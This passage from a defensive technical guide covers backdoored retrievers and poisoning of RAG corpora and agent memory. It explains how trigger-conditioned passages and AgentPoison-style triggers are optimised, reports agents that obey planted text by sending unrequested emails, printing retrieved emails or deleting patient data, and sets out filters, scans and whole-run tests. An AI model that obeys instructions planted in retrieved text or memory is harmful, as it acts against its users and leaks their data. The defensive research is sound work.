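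The formula used by Zhao and colleagues doesn't suit a natural trigger, such as a town's name, because the name is part of the question's meaning. The formula would move the question with the name back to (1.0, 0.2), but the clean encoder puts it at (0.8, 0.6). A heating company can't use a retriever that ignores the names of boilers, so if one of those names were the trigger, it would have to pair questions that contain the name with their correct passages instead.

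Xu and colleagues' work on hiding backdoors gives a hint of how training on triggered questions with their correct passages would affect a backdoor. They included such pairs in one brief stage of training. On HotpotQA, this raised the triggered F1 score from 30.28 to 36.36, but the promoted article still reached the top three for 98.8% of the triggered questions. They were trying to keep the backdoor, so longer training might have removed more of it.

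### When to repair and when to discard

Discarding a suspect retriever should be the default. The successful repairs depended on finding the trigger, and the defender can't know whether the attacker planted others. Retraining from a trusted base model on trusted training pairs avoids this uncertainty, and Chapagain and colleagues use it as the standard for judging their repairs.

| Situation | Action |
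|---|---|
| A trusted model is nearly as accurate | Discard the suspect |
| The trigger is unknown, or a wrong passage could injure someone | Discard, even if accuracy falls |
| The operator's own training pairs were poisoned | Remove them and train again from the base |
| A known publisher's model has a harmless quirk, such as a sticky token | Repair and test |
| The trigger is known, no trusted model comes close, and errors do little harm | Repair, test, and run a second retriever beside it |

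The new model must not be derived from the suspect retriever. Using the suspect to select training pairs or hard negatives is also unwise, because its selections for triggered questions may transfer the backdoor to the new model. The 2025 survey notes that attackers have already used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, to transfer backdoors.

Another option in the survey is to mix the suspect's weights with those of a clean model. If an equal mix put the library's triggered question halfway between its two positions, at (0.5, 0.8), the loan advertisement would still rank first, scoring 0.77 against 0.69 for the opening hours. Anyone who has the clean base model needed for mixing can usually fine-tune that model instead.

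### Rebuilding the index

Changing the passage encoder changes every passage's vector, so the operator has to rebuild the index. Scores from a new query encoder and an old index mean little. This applies to repaired models as well as new ones, and Xu and colleagues built a new index for every version they tested. Avoiding a rebuild is therefore a reason to repair a retriever rather than replace it only if the repair is limited to a separate query encoder.

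The time needed is the number of passages divided by the encoding speed. The graphics processors that Karpukhin and colleagues used in 2020 each encoded about 83 passages per second. At that speed:

- The heating company's 34,000 passages would take one processor about seven minutes.
- An archive of 500 million passages would take eight processors almost nine days.

Newer processors are faster, but newer models are often larger, so an operator should time a sample of 10,000 passages first. A vector of 768 four-byte coordinates takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the large archive's index would need 1.5 terabytes, or 3 terabytes while the old and new indexes both exist.

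Keeping both the old and new indexes for a while is worth the extra storage. The operator can add new documents to both, compare their results, and then switch the query encoder and the index together. Recording the model's hash with the index prevents anyone from later pairing that index with the wrong encoder. If the suspect model is too dangerous to leave running for nine days, the operator can use keyword search in the meantime.

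### Running two retrievers

A second retriever can also stay in place permanently. It should come from a different publisher and use a different base model, or else both retrievers may have inherited the same backdoor. Keyword search is a good choice because a formula such as BM25 has no trained weights in which to hide a trigger.

One common way to merge two lists gives each passage 1 / (60 + rank) points from every list that contains it. A promoted document that is first in the suspect retriever's list and missing from the other gets 1/61 = 0.016 points. A passage that is third in both gets 2/63 = 0.032 and ranks above it. The promoted document may still reach the prompt if the system uses the top five passages, but it no longer takes first place or pushes out passages that both retrievers found.

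If the backdoor suppresses useful evidence instead, the two lists may have no results in common. The merged list then alternates between them, and about half of the prompt comes from the clean retriever. Xu and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, so we don't know how much it would improve the answers.

In keyword search, a passage that repeats a product name can rank highly for it, which makes planting passages easier for someone who can edit the corpus. A second dense retriever avoids this weakness but needs its own index and has to encode every query again. With either one, the operator can also watch for signs of a backdoor by logging how much its results overlap with the suspect retriever's and looking for query words that make the overlap drop.

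### Testing the model after a repair

A repaired model should be given the tests that exposed the problem as well as an accuracy test. A lower detector score doesn't prove the repair worked, since attackers can lower the score without removing the backdoor. Answer scores can also mislead. In one case, the F1 score rose by six points but the promoted article kept appearing.

Suppose the heating company's engineer repairs the downloaded Spanish retriever as an experiment. She picks 200 questions that should retrieve the same passage whether or not the customer mentions a boiler, such as how to book a visit. She inserts the suspected trigger, the name of a gas boiler, into each question. She then does the same with the name of the boiler's successor, which she left out of the repair. The figures are invented.

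| Model | Correct passage in top five, no name | Correct passage, boiler's name | Discontinued boiler's instructions returned, boiler's name | Instructions returned, successor's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house version | 170 | 158 | 4 | 6 |
| Download | 172 | 36 | 184 | 131 |
| Download after clean fine-tuning | 173 | 39 | 181 | 127 |
| Download after training with the boiler's name | 171 | 156 | 5 | 74 |

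All four models would pass if judged by the first column alone. The next two columns show that clean fine-tuning achieved nothing. Training with the boiler's name seems to have worked in those columns, but it didn't remove the backdoor, because the last column shows that a similar name still brings up the instructions for 74 questions, compared with six in the in-house version.

She could add the successor's name to the training and test again with a third boiler. Each round would remove one more name she had thought of, while the in-house version already passes.

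## Checking the corpus for passages tied to trigger words

The heating company has kept its in-house Spanish model, which passed every test. But someone could still plant a passage tied to a trigger word in the public wiki. A scan of the model would not find it, so the company also has to search the corpus.

### Why a passage can respond to one word

To build a trigger-conditioned passage p for a trigger t, Chaudhari and colleagues take n ordinary questions q₁ to qₙ and minimise

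L = (1/n) Σ [ s(qᵢ, p) − s(qᵢ + t, p) ]

where qᵢ + t is a question with the trigger added. The loss falls when the passage moves away from the ordinary questions or closer to the triggered ones. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BadRAG*, pursue the same two aims with a contrastive loss. In both attacks, a program changes the words of the passage step by step and keeps the changes that help, which tends to leave some garbled text.

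The attack works only if the trigger moves different questions in roughly the same direction. Embedding models tend to do this, moving all the questions that mention a given name or topic towards the same region. In the library example, the town's name shifts the question by (−0.2, 0.4), which raises the planted passage's score by 0.26. If the name moved every question in a different direction, the shifts would largely cancel out, and no single passage could gain from all of them.

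Some words shift a query's vector much more than others. Chaudhari and colleagues tested 198 words from real search queries. For each word, they took 50 queries that contained it and 50 that didn't, and measured the distance between the average vectors of the two groups. This distance predicted fairly well whether an attack on that word would work, especially when it was very large or very small. About half of the words were usable, though the researchers set a low threshold, requiring only that the attack succeed more than once.

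A defender can make the same measurement with 100 encodings per word and no access to the corpus. The heating company could rank its 400 product names this way and start its search with the names that shift the encodings of questions the most.

### A few passages for a whole topic

A topic has many possible trigger words, and a separate passage for each would be conspicuous. Xue and colleagues collected terms associated with a topic, such as a political party, and built a passage for each term. They then grouped the passages whose vectors were close together and merged each group into one passage that responds to all of its terms. Ten merged passages reached the results for 98.2% of the triggered questions. When the researchers optimised passages for the whole topic instead, ten passages reached the results for 29.6% of those questions, and 200 did so for 71.5%.

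Success depended heavily on the retriever. The table gives the share of triggered questions for which a planted passage reached the top ten. DPR, by Karpukhin and colleagues, and ANCE are both retrievers trained on labelled pairs.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 16.9% | 35.7% | 42.9% |
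| ANCE, trained on MS MARCO | 74.9% | 29.6% | 81.5% |

The rate never exceeded 0.54% for clean questions. DPR and ANCE were each hardest to attack on the question set they had been trained on. Two retrievers are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests fine-tuning on an operator's own questions may make planted passages less effective.

Xue and colleagues say that ten passages were 0.04% of the corpus. That is right for their SQuAD corpus, which had about 23,000 passages. Their Natural Questions corpus had 2.6 million, so ten passages would be 0.0004% of it.

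The passages had a large effect on the language models of 2024. GPT-4 refused to answer 74.6% of triggered questions from Natural Questions, compared with 0.01% of clean questions, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. Claude 3 refused to answer 99.5% of the triggered questions.

The researchers also used the passages to change the tone of answers. With ten planted passages, the share of GPT-4's answers that were negative rose from 0.22% to 72% for Donald Trump and from 3% to 79% for TikTok. The quality ratings of the answers hardly changed. The planted text came from real articles that were one-sided but true, so fact-checking would not have caught it.

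### One document for one name

Chaudhari and colleagues needed only one planted document. They tested 13 triggers, mostly the names of brands and celebrities, with three retrievers and seven language models. In the main experiment, they tried each trigger on 25 real queries that already contained it. With Contriever, the document reached the top five for 89% to 100% of these queries, depending on the trigger. The range was 38% to 71% with DPR and 52% to 93% with a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

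The document contained instructions for the language model. Four small models gave hostile opinions about the trigger in 80% to 96% of their answers, and never did so without the attack. Refusals are harder to interpret, because some models often refused without the attack. One version of Gemma refused 57% of the questions about Spotify before the attack and 67% after it. GPT-4 refused 11% to 25% of the questions in the attack, and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68%. In another test, Llama 3 had access to an email tool, and in over half of the cases the document caused it to send an email that the user hadn't asked for.

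The attack also worked on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about the files on a user's computer. The researchers didn't know which retriever it used, so they built their documents for Contriever. One document made the program disparage the Xbox. When a question contained the word "credit", another document, hidden among about 50,000 emails, made the program print the emails it had retrieved. The demonstrations used a few questions, so they don't give a success rate.

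That result is surprising, because documents built for one retriever usually failed on others. Documents built for Contriever reached the top five in the fine-tuned Contriever only 16% of the time, and never in DPR or ANCE. The heating company's in-house fine-tuning may therefore protect it somewhat from outsiders who build their documents using the public model. Because such documents transfer poorly, comparing retrievers may also help detect them. If a page ranks first in one retriever and far down in an unrelated one, someone may have written it for the first.

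### A later benchmark and a missing baseline

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated both attacks with GPT-4o mini as the language model. Their benchmark has a separate class for attacks that make a system refuse any question containing a trigger. It also includes an attack, designed for agents with a memory, that tunes the trigger and the passage together. The table gives the share of triggered questions that the system refused when passages were scored by inner product and by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

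| Question set | BadRAG, inner product | BadRAG, cosine | Phantom, inner product | Phantom, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 81% | 35% | 97% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 77% | 30% | 97% | 0% |
| MS MARCO | 72% | 6% | 97% | 0% |

In the library example, the planted passage's rank depends on the scoring method. By inner product, it scores 0.94 for the question with the town's name and ranks first. By cosine similarity, it scores 0.91 and ranks third, behind the passages on the building's history (0.99) and the opening hours (0.95). Part of the planted passage's advantage under inner product came from its longer vector, and cosine similarity ignores vector length.

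Switching to cosine similarity is an easy precaution for a retriever that works well with it, but not a complete defence. A passage whose vector points in exactly the same direction as the triggered question would score 1.00 and rank first. For the same question without the name, it would score 0.90 and rank third. The attacker only has to match the triggered question's direction more closely, and can optimise for this if they know the system uses cosine similarity.

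Some of the refusals in the benchmark were not caused by the planted passages. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phantom's apparent success on Natural Questions rose from 0% to 43%. Changing the language model doesn't change what the retriever returns, and Phantom's passage was almost never in the top five, so the model must have refused for other reasons. The researchers note that adding a trigger to a question was often enough to produce "I don't know", and they had screened the questions only with GPT-4o mini. BadRAG's 68% with Gemini 2.0 Flash probably includes many such refusals too.

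### Filters that look for odd passages

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text, so garbled text scores high and a filter can flag it. Xue and colleagues found their optimised passages hard to distinguish from ordinary ones this way. The garbled part was short and the rest was fluent, so the average perplexity looked normal.

Suppose a planted page has 20 garbled words that each score 9 on a logarithmic scale and 180 fluent words that each score 3. The page's average is 3.6, which a legitimate page full of part numbers could easily exceed. Scoring every run of 20 words separately would expose the garbled words, but it would also flag the part numbers. None of these studies tested that method.

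In the benchmark, the perplexity filter apparently caught none of BadRAG's passages on Natural Questions and all of them on HotpotQA, without discarding legitimate passages in either case. Zhang and colleagues say that a threshold is hard to choose when a corpus contains many kinds of text. Some of their other detection figures contradict each other, so the difference between the two datasets may not be reliable. An operator should set the threshold using its own documents and test it with planted examples.

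Long and colleagues' ungrammatical passages are even harder to filter, although they work only with an altered retriever. A few grammar mistakes barely change a passage's perplexity score, so a filter strict enough to remove these passages would also remove many legitimate wiki pages. Long and colleagues report that the passages were highly resistant to three defences.

Norm filters flag passages with unusually long vectors, since length raises a passage's inner product with every question it resembles. Xue and colleagues found that their passages had vectors of ordinary length. They argue that a passage aimed at one group of similar questions doesn't need a long vector, unlike one that has to match every question. In the benchmark, the norm filter caught none of BadRAG's passages on either question set, but it was unlikely to catch them because the benchmark used cosine similarity, which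 gives an attacker no benefit from longer vectors.

### Defences that act on the question or the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested these filters alongside five other defences on Natural Questions, using cosine similarity. Phantom's passage was almost never retrieved in this setting, so the Phantom results mainly show each defence's side effects.

| Defence | What it does | BadRAG, refused | Phantom, refused | Phantom, correct |
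|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 35% | 0% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 34% | 30% | 69% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes garbled passages | 35% | 4% | 96% |
| Norm filter | Removes passages with long vectors | 36% | 3% | 96% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines | 30% | 14% | 84% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to judge whether the passages help | 15% | 0% | 98% |
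| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with the model's own knowledge | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious groups of passages, then uses the model's own knowledge | 1% | 0% | 82% |

Paraphrasing did nothing against BadRAG and probably caused most of the 30% refusals in the next column. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), paraphrasing is meant to reduce the overlap in wording between the question and the planted passage. It worked when the triggers were grammar mistakes, but a good paraphrase keeps a trigger like the boiler's name.

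AstuteRAG and TrustRAG look much better, but both rely on what the language model learned in training. The model can use that to check a passage about a famous person, but its training didn't cover the heating company's internal manuals, so the company shouldn't expect the same protection. When Zhang and colleagues added many correct passages to the corpus, TrustRAG also often discarded all five retrieved passages, even though they were harmless.

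Papers from 2026 mostly address planted passages that state false facts. Coordinated planted documents tend to resemble each other more than legitimate ones do, so *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for tight clusters among the retrieved passages, but a single document like Phantom's doesn't form one.

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) leaves out each retrieved passage in turn and measures how much the answer changes. On Natural Questions, this reduced attack success to zero with 5% to 30% poisoned text. Leaving out a passage that instructs the model to refuse should also change the answer a lot. But so should leaving out a legitimate page when no other page answers the question, which is common in a company's own documents. With five passages, the method also needs six answers per question instead of one.

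A low attack success rate after a defence can hide new errors, as the paraphrasing row shows. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) therefore saves four matched answers for each question. An operator can do something similar by asking every test question with and without the planted passage, and with and without the defence. The paper also tests planted passages that do harm only when combined with honest ones. Someone reading the passages one at a time could easily approve them.

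### Removing the name and comparing ranks

Xue and colleagues suggest blanking out one word of the question at a time and watching the scores. If the word is the trigger, the planted passage's score drops sharply. Blanking one word often isn't enough to detect a two-word trigger, and blanking two at a time also makes the scores of clean questions vary more. A company that knows its product names can avoid part of this problem by removing each name as a whole.

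Suppose a customer of the heating company asks for a copy of the invoice for a heat pump, gives the pump's name, and gets an answer about returning faulty goods. The engineer repeats the search without the name, then with another heat pump's name. The table gives each passage's rank, using invented figures.

| Passage | Original question | Name removed | Another pump's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page on returns | 1 | 8,912 | 5,340 |
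| Copies of invoices | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Manual for this pump | 3 | 415 | 62 |
| Payment methods | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Retrieval of both the wiki page and the harmless manual depends on the name, so one question can't distinguish them. A harmless page about the pump should come up mainly for questions about the pump, while a planted one has to come up for any question containing the name. The engineer therefore writes 60 questions containing the name, 30 about running the pump and 30 about other matters, such as appointments and changes of address. She counts how often each page reaches the top five for each set.

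| Passage | Running the pump | Other matters | All 60, name removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual for this pump | 28 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 6 of 60 |
| Wiki page on returns | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 60 |

The page on returns comes up for nearly every question that includes the name. She then deletes one paragraph of the page at a time and encodes the rest again. Without the third paragraph, the page reaches the top five for only one of the 60 questions, and the edit history shows that a new account added that paragraph nine days ago. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) includes an automatic method of this kind. According to *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), the method masks tokens in a passage to check whether the passage is suspicious.

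The engineer removes the paragraph, checks the account's other edits, and searches the logs for customers who have mentioned the pump by name in the last nine days.

She can also run the test without waiting for a complaint. She would insert each of the company's 400 product names and the 3,000 most frequent words in its logs into the 30 questions about other matters, which makes 102,000 queries. Encoding them at 2,000 queries a second takes less than a minute, so the scan could run every night before the new copy of the wiki goes live. It would list each page that reaches the top five for most of the 30 questions when a particular word is inserted, but for none of them without it.

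The internal documents can help her choose the cut-off, because outsiders can't edit them. If no internal page comes up for more than 12 of the 30 questions, a wiki page that comes up for 25 is worth inspecting. She should also add together the counts for related words, since a merged passage like BadRAG's may respond to a dozen such words. The scan would miss triggers that aren't on the list and passages that work only for questions on one subject.

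### Limiting what one source can contribute

The company could also allow at most one wiki page in the top five. This would stop ten planted passages from filling the prompt, and a single false claim would appear alongside four passages from the company's own documents. The limit would do less against a document containing instructions for the language model, since Phantom's attack needed only one document. It would also exclude useful passages when the answer is spread over several wiki pages.

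Adding correct passages to the corpus may also help. When Zhang and colleagues added five for each test question, BadRAG's success on Natural Questions fell from 35% to 1%. The test favoured the defender, because every added passage began with the exact question and the system used cosine similarity. A company can still try something similar for its most common questions by writing help pages that open with the words its customers use.

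Chaudhari and colleagues suggest stricter control over who can add documents, though they note that this leaves the system with less information. The heating company could keep the wiki but hold back edits from accounts less than a month old and publish the rest after the nightly scan. A patient attacker can wait out the month, but the company would have more time to notice several new accounts editing pages about the same pump.

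## Testing agents that search or keep a memory

So far, the heating company's assistant has searched once per question and written an answer. Suppose the company turns it into an agent that can search several times, look up how it handled earlier cases, book engineers and issue refunds. A planted passage could then influence these actions as well as make the agent give customers false information.

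The agent splits a customer's question into smaller ones and decides after each search whether to continue. A bad passage can affect that decision, the next query and the answer.

Past cases also affect an agent differently from ordinary passages such as manual pages, which give it facts. A record of a past case shows what the agent did about a similar request, and the agent tends to do the same again. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) divides attacks on agent memory into two stages: getting the agent to retrieve a poisoned record and getting it to imitate that record. A test needs to measure both, because an agent may retrieve a poisoned record without imitating it.

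### A trigger that leads to an empty region

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed AgentPoison, an attack for both stages. The memory in their tests is a list of past requests, each paired with a response. The agent finds the past requests whose vectors are most similar to the new request's vector and puts those pairs in the prompt as examples. The attacker adds a few pairs in which the request contains a trigger and the response leads to harm.

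Phantom and BadRAG start from a name or topic that people already mention and search for a passage to match it. AgentPoison's attacker searches for the trigger instead, by minimising

L = L_uniqueness + λ · L_compactness

L_uniqueness is minus the average distance between triggered requests and the centres of the clusters that ordinary requests form, so it falls as the triggered requests move away from those centres. L_compactness is the average distance between the triggered requests and their mean, so it falls as they move closer together. The search also favours triggers that read smoothly and make the language model choose the harmful action.

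Suppose two customers' requests have the vectors (1.0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8), and the memory holds honest records at the same two points. The trigger moves the requests to (−0.7, 0.7) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the attacker has planted a record at (−0.75, 0.65). Both triggered requests have a cosine similarity of about 1.00 with the planted record and at most 0.14 with the honest ones. Without the trigger, the requests have a similarity of at most 0.07 with the planted record.

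Because no clean records lie near the triggered requests, a few planted ones can fill all the results even if the memory holds thousands of others. Requests without the trigger stay far from the planted records, so the agent handles them normally.

The trigger is usually something no customer would type by accident, like a rare token, which is a drawback for the attacker. But the attacker can hide it in a web page or document that a user will ask the agent to read.

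### Three agents and three success rates

Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that manages health records.

| Agent | Records in memory | Planted records | Harmful action | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 (0.09%) | Decides to stop suddenly | The planned path strays too far from the correct one |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | Cites the trigger in its reasoning | Gives a wrong or unhelpful answer |
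| Health records | 700 | 2 (0.29%) | Decides to delete a patient's data | Writes a command that deletes data |

The paper gives a poisoning rate below 0.1% throughout, but two records out of 700 is about 0.29%. The next table gives the results with GPT-3.5 and a retriever trained with a contrastive loss.

| Agent | Every retrieved record was planted | Harmful action, after such a retrieval | Harmful outcome | Clean accuracy, before and after |
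|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 91.6%, 91.1% |
| Question answering | 65.5% | 73.6% | 58.6% | 66.7%, 65.7% |
| Health records | 98.9% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 73.0%, 72.9% |

Across all the language models and retrievers tested, the attack's average success rate was 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for the action and 62.6% for the outcome, and clean accuracy fell by 0.74 points. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure.

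For the driving agent, multiplying the two stage rates, 80.0% and 68.5%, gives 55%, close to the 56.8% of cases with a harmful outcome. The health agent decided to delete data in about 97% of cases but wrote the command in only 58%, so something later in the system often stopped it.

The attack's success rate against the question-answering agent is harder to interpret because it apparently includes ordinary mistakes. Using Llama 3, the agent answered only 47.5% of clean questions correctly. The reported success rate was 72.3%, but only about 13% of the questions led to both a fully poisoned retrieval and the intended reasoning. An operator who repeats such a test should first measure how often the outcome counted as a success occurs without the trigger.

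The health agent originally had only four records in its memory. Nearly every attack the researchers tried succeeded against such a small memory, so they added 700 records. An operator should therefore be most careful about who can write to an agent's memory in its first weeks, when it holds few records.

Reading the records may not expose the attack. The driving agent's planted records were real cases where stopping was the right decision, with only the trigger added. A reviewer who checked each decision would have approved them all, just as someone auditing labels would approve the pairs in the grammar-mistake attack.

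Isolation is a better clue to planted records, so an operator can look for small groups of records that are close to each other and far from everything else. An attacker could avoid this check by dropping the uniqueness term, but without it the retrieval rate fell from 80.0% to 57.4% for the driving agent and from 65.5% to 25.5% for the question-answering agent. The check is untested. It would also flag legitimate records on unusual subjects, and it would miss a single planted record, which forms no group.

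Rewording each request before the search cut harmful outcomes from 58.3% to 17.0% for the health agent, but only from 56.8% to 50.0% for the driving agent, and it didn't reduce them for the question-answering agent. The health agent's trigger was by far the least natural of the three, measured by perplexity, so rewording probably removed it more often.

### Writing to memory through conversation

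AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can add records directly. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) object in *MemPoison* that attackers can often only talk to the agent, and that many agents extract the important facts from a conversation and rewrite them before storing anything. This process may drop a meaningless trigger or store it apart from the harmful content.

Their own attack is built to survive the rewriting. The trigger resembles a name, because language models usually copy names unchanged, and a sentence links the trigger to the harmful content so that the agent stores both in one record. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases.

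This matters most when several people share one memory, as in a workplace assistant that reads a group chat. If the heating company's agent kept one memory for all customers, a customer could plant a record that affected the others. Separate memories would prevent that, but the agent could still pick up poisoned text from a web page or email it read for one customer.

### A backdoored retriever in the search loop

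AgentPoison changes the stored data, while the attack by Xu and colleagues changes only the retriever. Their search agent ran on a small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained backdoors with three aims:

- **Suppress useful evidence.** For each search, they marked as correct a passage that the original retriever had scored very low.
- **Promote one document.** They marked the same existing document as correct in every search.
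- **Prolong the search.** They trained a separate model on records of earlier searches to tell passages after which the agent stopped from passages after which it continued. They used its scores to choose which passages to mark as correct.

For the first aim, they poisoned 9.1% of the training examples. The F1 score was 18.8 to 30.9 points lower for triggered questions than for clean ones. The drop was larger on HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine evidence from several documents.

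The second backdoor promoted the cathedral article mentioned earlier:

| Question set and retriever | Searches per clean question | Searches per triggered question | Article returned in every search | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 2.22 | 3.00 | 100% | 29.0 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 2.23 | 3.11 | 99.8% | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 1.58 | 2.50 | 100% | 22.5 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 1.61 | 2.56 | 99.9% | 25.2 |

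The agent made almost one extra search per question, although the attackers hadn't trained for that, and the extra searches didn't correct its answers. Some wrong answers seem to have come from the article. In one example, the agent said that the helicopter that carries the American president is Leonardo da Vinci, whom the article mentions.

The third backdoor came in three strengths. The table shows the strongest.

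| Average per question | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Tokens at the end | 1,482 | 2,683 | 1,034 | 1,931 |
| Seconds to finish | 862 | 1,551 | 541 | 1,221 |
| F1 | 54.8 | 25.9 | 80.8 | 56.9 |

The trigger increased the number of searches by 78% to 88% and the time by 80% to 126%. The times are less reliable than the other figures because the researchers measured them from the start of a large batch of questions, so they include waiting. The times also varied between runs on clean questions. Compared with the unmodified retriever, the time increased by 65% on HotpotQA and 100% on TriviaQA.

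The three attacks overlap in their effects. The backdoor meant to promote a document also made the agent search longer, and the one meant to prolong searches also ruined many answers. In several published examples, the evidence-suppressing backdoor kept the agent searching until it reached its limit of five searches and gave no answer. An unexplained rise in the number of searches can therefore be a sign of any of these attacks.

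### How the trigger reaches every search

If the user's original question contains the trigger, every search contains it too, because this system sends the retriever that question together with each new query. This happens even though the attacker controls neither the agent nor its queries.

The system follows a design from *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *Agentic-R* includes the original question with the agent's current query because a passage should help answer both. It leaves out the agent's earlier queries because including them made retrieval worse in its tests. An agent's queries can usually be understood on their own, without words like "it" that refer to something earlier.

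Some agents send only the query they have just written. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but it should work much like paraphrasing, which removes grammar mistakes and odd phrases but usually keeps product names.

Suppose the name appears in 90% of first queries and 50% of later ones, independently. In a run of three searches, all three queries would contain the name only 22.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5), but at least one would contain it 97.5% of the time. The agent would have more chances to find good evidence, but nearly every run would still include a poisoned search.

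The agent can also introduce a trigger that the user never typed. It might use a common word such as "author" in its query, or copy a name from a passage it has just read. If a promoted document contains its own trigger, the agent could copy that trigger into later queries and keep retrieving the document. Sending only the agent's query probably weakens a persistent backdoor, but an operator should check the logs for how often suspected triggers appear in the agent's queries.

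### Poison from ordinary tool results

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests memory poisoning that needs no trigger. For example, an agent using email might read a message claiming that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without a memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with a memory might store the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice too.

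Their benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. In the main tests, the researchers add an instruction to one tool result in the first task and do not intervene again. Each later task starts with a fresh prompt plus whatever the memory system retrieves, so the instruction can affect later tasks only through the memory.

The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on 93 sequences that each stay within one kind of work. The researchers had refined the instructions for each memory system by trial and error in a separate environment.

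| Memory system | Obeyed in the first task | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed in later tasks | Sequences with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 25% | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the instruction immediately in only 4% of sequences but later in 30%, so a test that ended with the first task would have missed most of the harm. Without refinement, the instructions worked less often but still succeeded later in 15% to 46% of sequences.

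The memory system made a large difference. Graphiti can store a whole session but returns short facts extracted from it, which often leave out the instruction. Mem0 stores only extracted facts, so some instructions never entered its memory. Letta shows the agent part of its memory in every task, whatever the task is about.

Poison can also spread to new records. When an agent obeys the instruction and stores a record of what it did, that record becomes another example to follow. With A-MEM, half of the poisoned retrievals contained both the original record and a later copy, and another 13% contained only copies. Deleting the original record would therefore not have removed all the poison.

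A fuller memory offered some protection. When the researchers first loaded about 50 harmless conversations and mixed the four kinds of work, the agent obeyed in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the language model. With GLM-5.3-Flash and Letta, the agent retrieved the poison in every later task but obeyed it in only 15% of them. An operator therefore has to test the specific combination of model and memory system it will deploy.

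None of this is a backdoor in the sense used for retrievers, because no particular word activates it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack that comes closer. The attacker aims a stored instruction at one kind of request, such as scheduling a meeting, and it stays dormant until the user makes a similar request. The whole request acts as a natural trigger.

Memory also makes retrieval easier for the attacker. Chang, Bao and colleagues found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that, across 11 test collections, ordinary queries never retrieved planted instructions unless the attacker had optimised the text for retrieval. In MemoryDojo, the agent itself stores the instruction with the record of a real task, so similar tasks can retrieve it.

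### Testing whole runs

An operator can test an agent by giving it the same tasks with and without a suspected trigger and recording every query, list of results, action and token count until the agent finishes each task. Testing only single searches would miss a trigger that the agent introduces in its third query.

The heating company's engineer still has the Spanish retriever she rejected, and she uses it as a known bad example to check her new tests. If the tests don't flag it, they need fixing. She connects it to a copy of the agent that can't reach real customers or accounts, then runs 50 tasks with and without the gas boiler's name. The figures are invented.

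| Result for 50 tasks | In-house, no name | In-house, name | Download, no name | Download, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average searches | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Average tokens | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Discontinued boiler's instructions in every search | 0 | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| Correct result | 43 | 41 | 43 | 19 |

**Repeated documents.** The third row is the clearest evidence. Most of an agent's results should change as its queries change, so a document that appears in every search needs an explanation. The engineer should use varied tasks, compare the count of repeated documents with the in-house retriever's, as before, and leave out runs with only one search.

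**Resource use per query.** Like the lists of results, the logged resource use needs to be grouped by product name and other common words in the questions, because an overall average can hide a trigger's effect. If 0.8% of questions contain the trigger and it raises their number of searches by 78%, the average across all questions rises by only 0.6%.

Detecting a small increase in searches requires many tasks. The weakest version of the search-prolonging backdoor raised the average number of searches on HotpotQA from 2.15 to 2.50. If the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of two searches, a tester needs about 130 pairs for an increase of that size to equal two standard errors. Fifty pairs are more than enough for the strongest version.

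A limit on searches and tokens caps the cost, but a backdoor can still make the agent use up its allowance and return nothing. The company should count how often this happens and pass the affected customers to a person.

### Testing what enters the memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. Operators therefore need to test an agent's memory separately, even if the agent has those defences.

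The engineer can do this with a harmless instruction, such as a request on a test page to add a certain word to all future booking notes:

1. Let the agent read the page during an ordinary task, and record whether it obeys at once.
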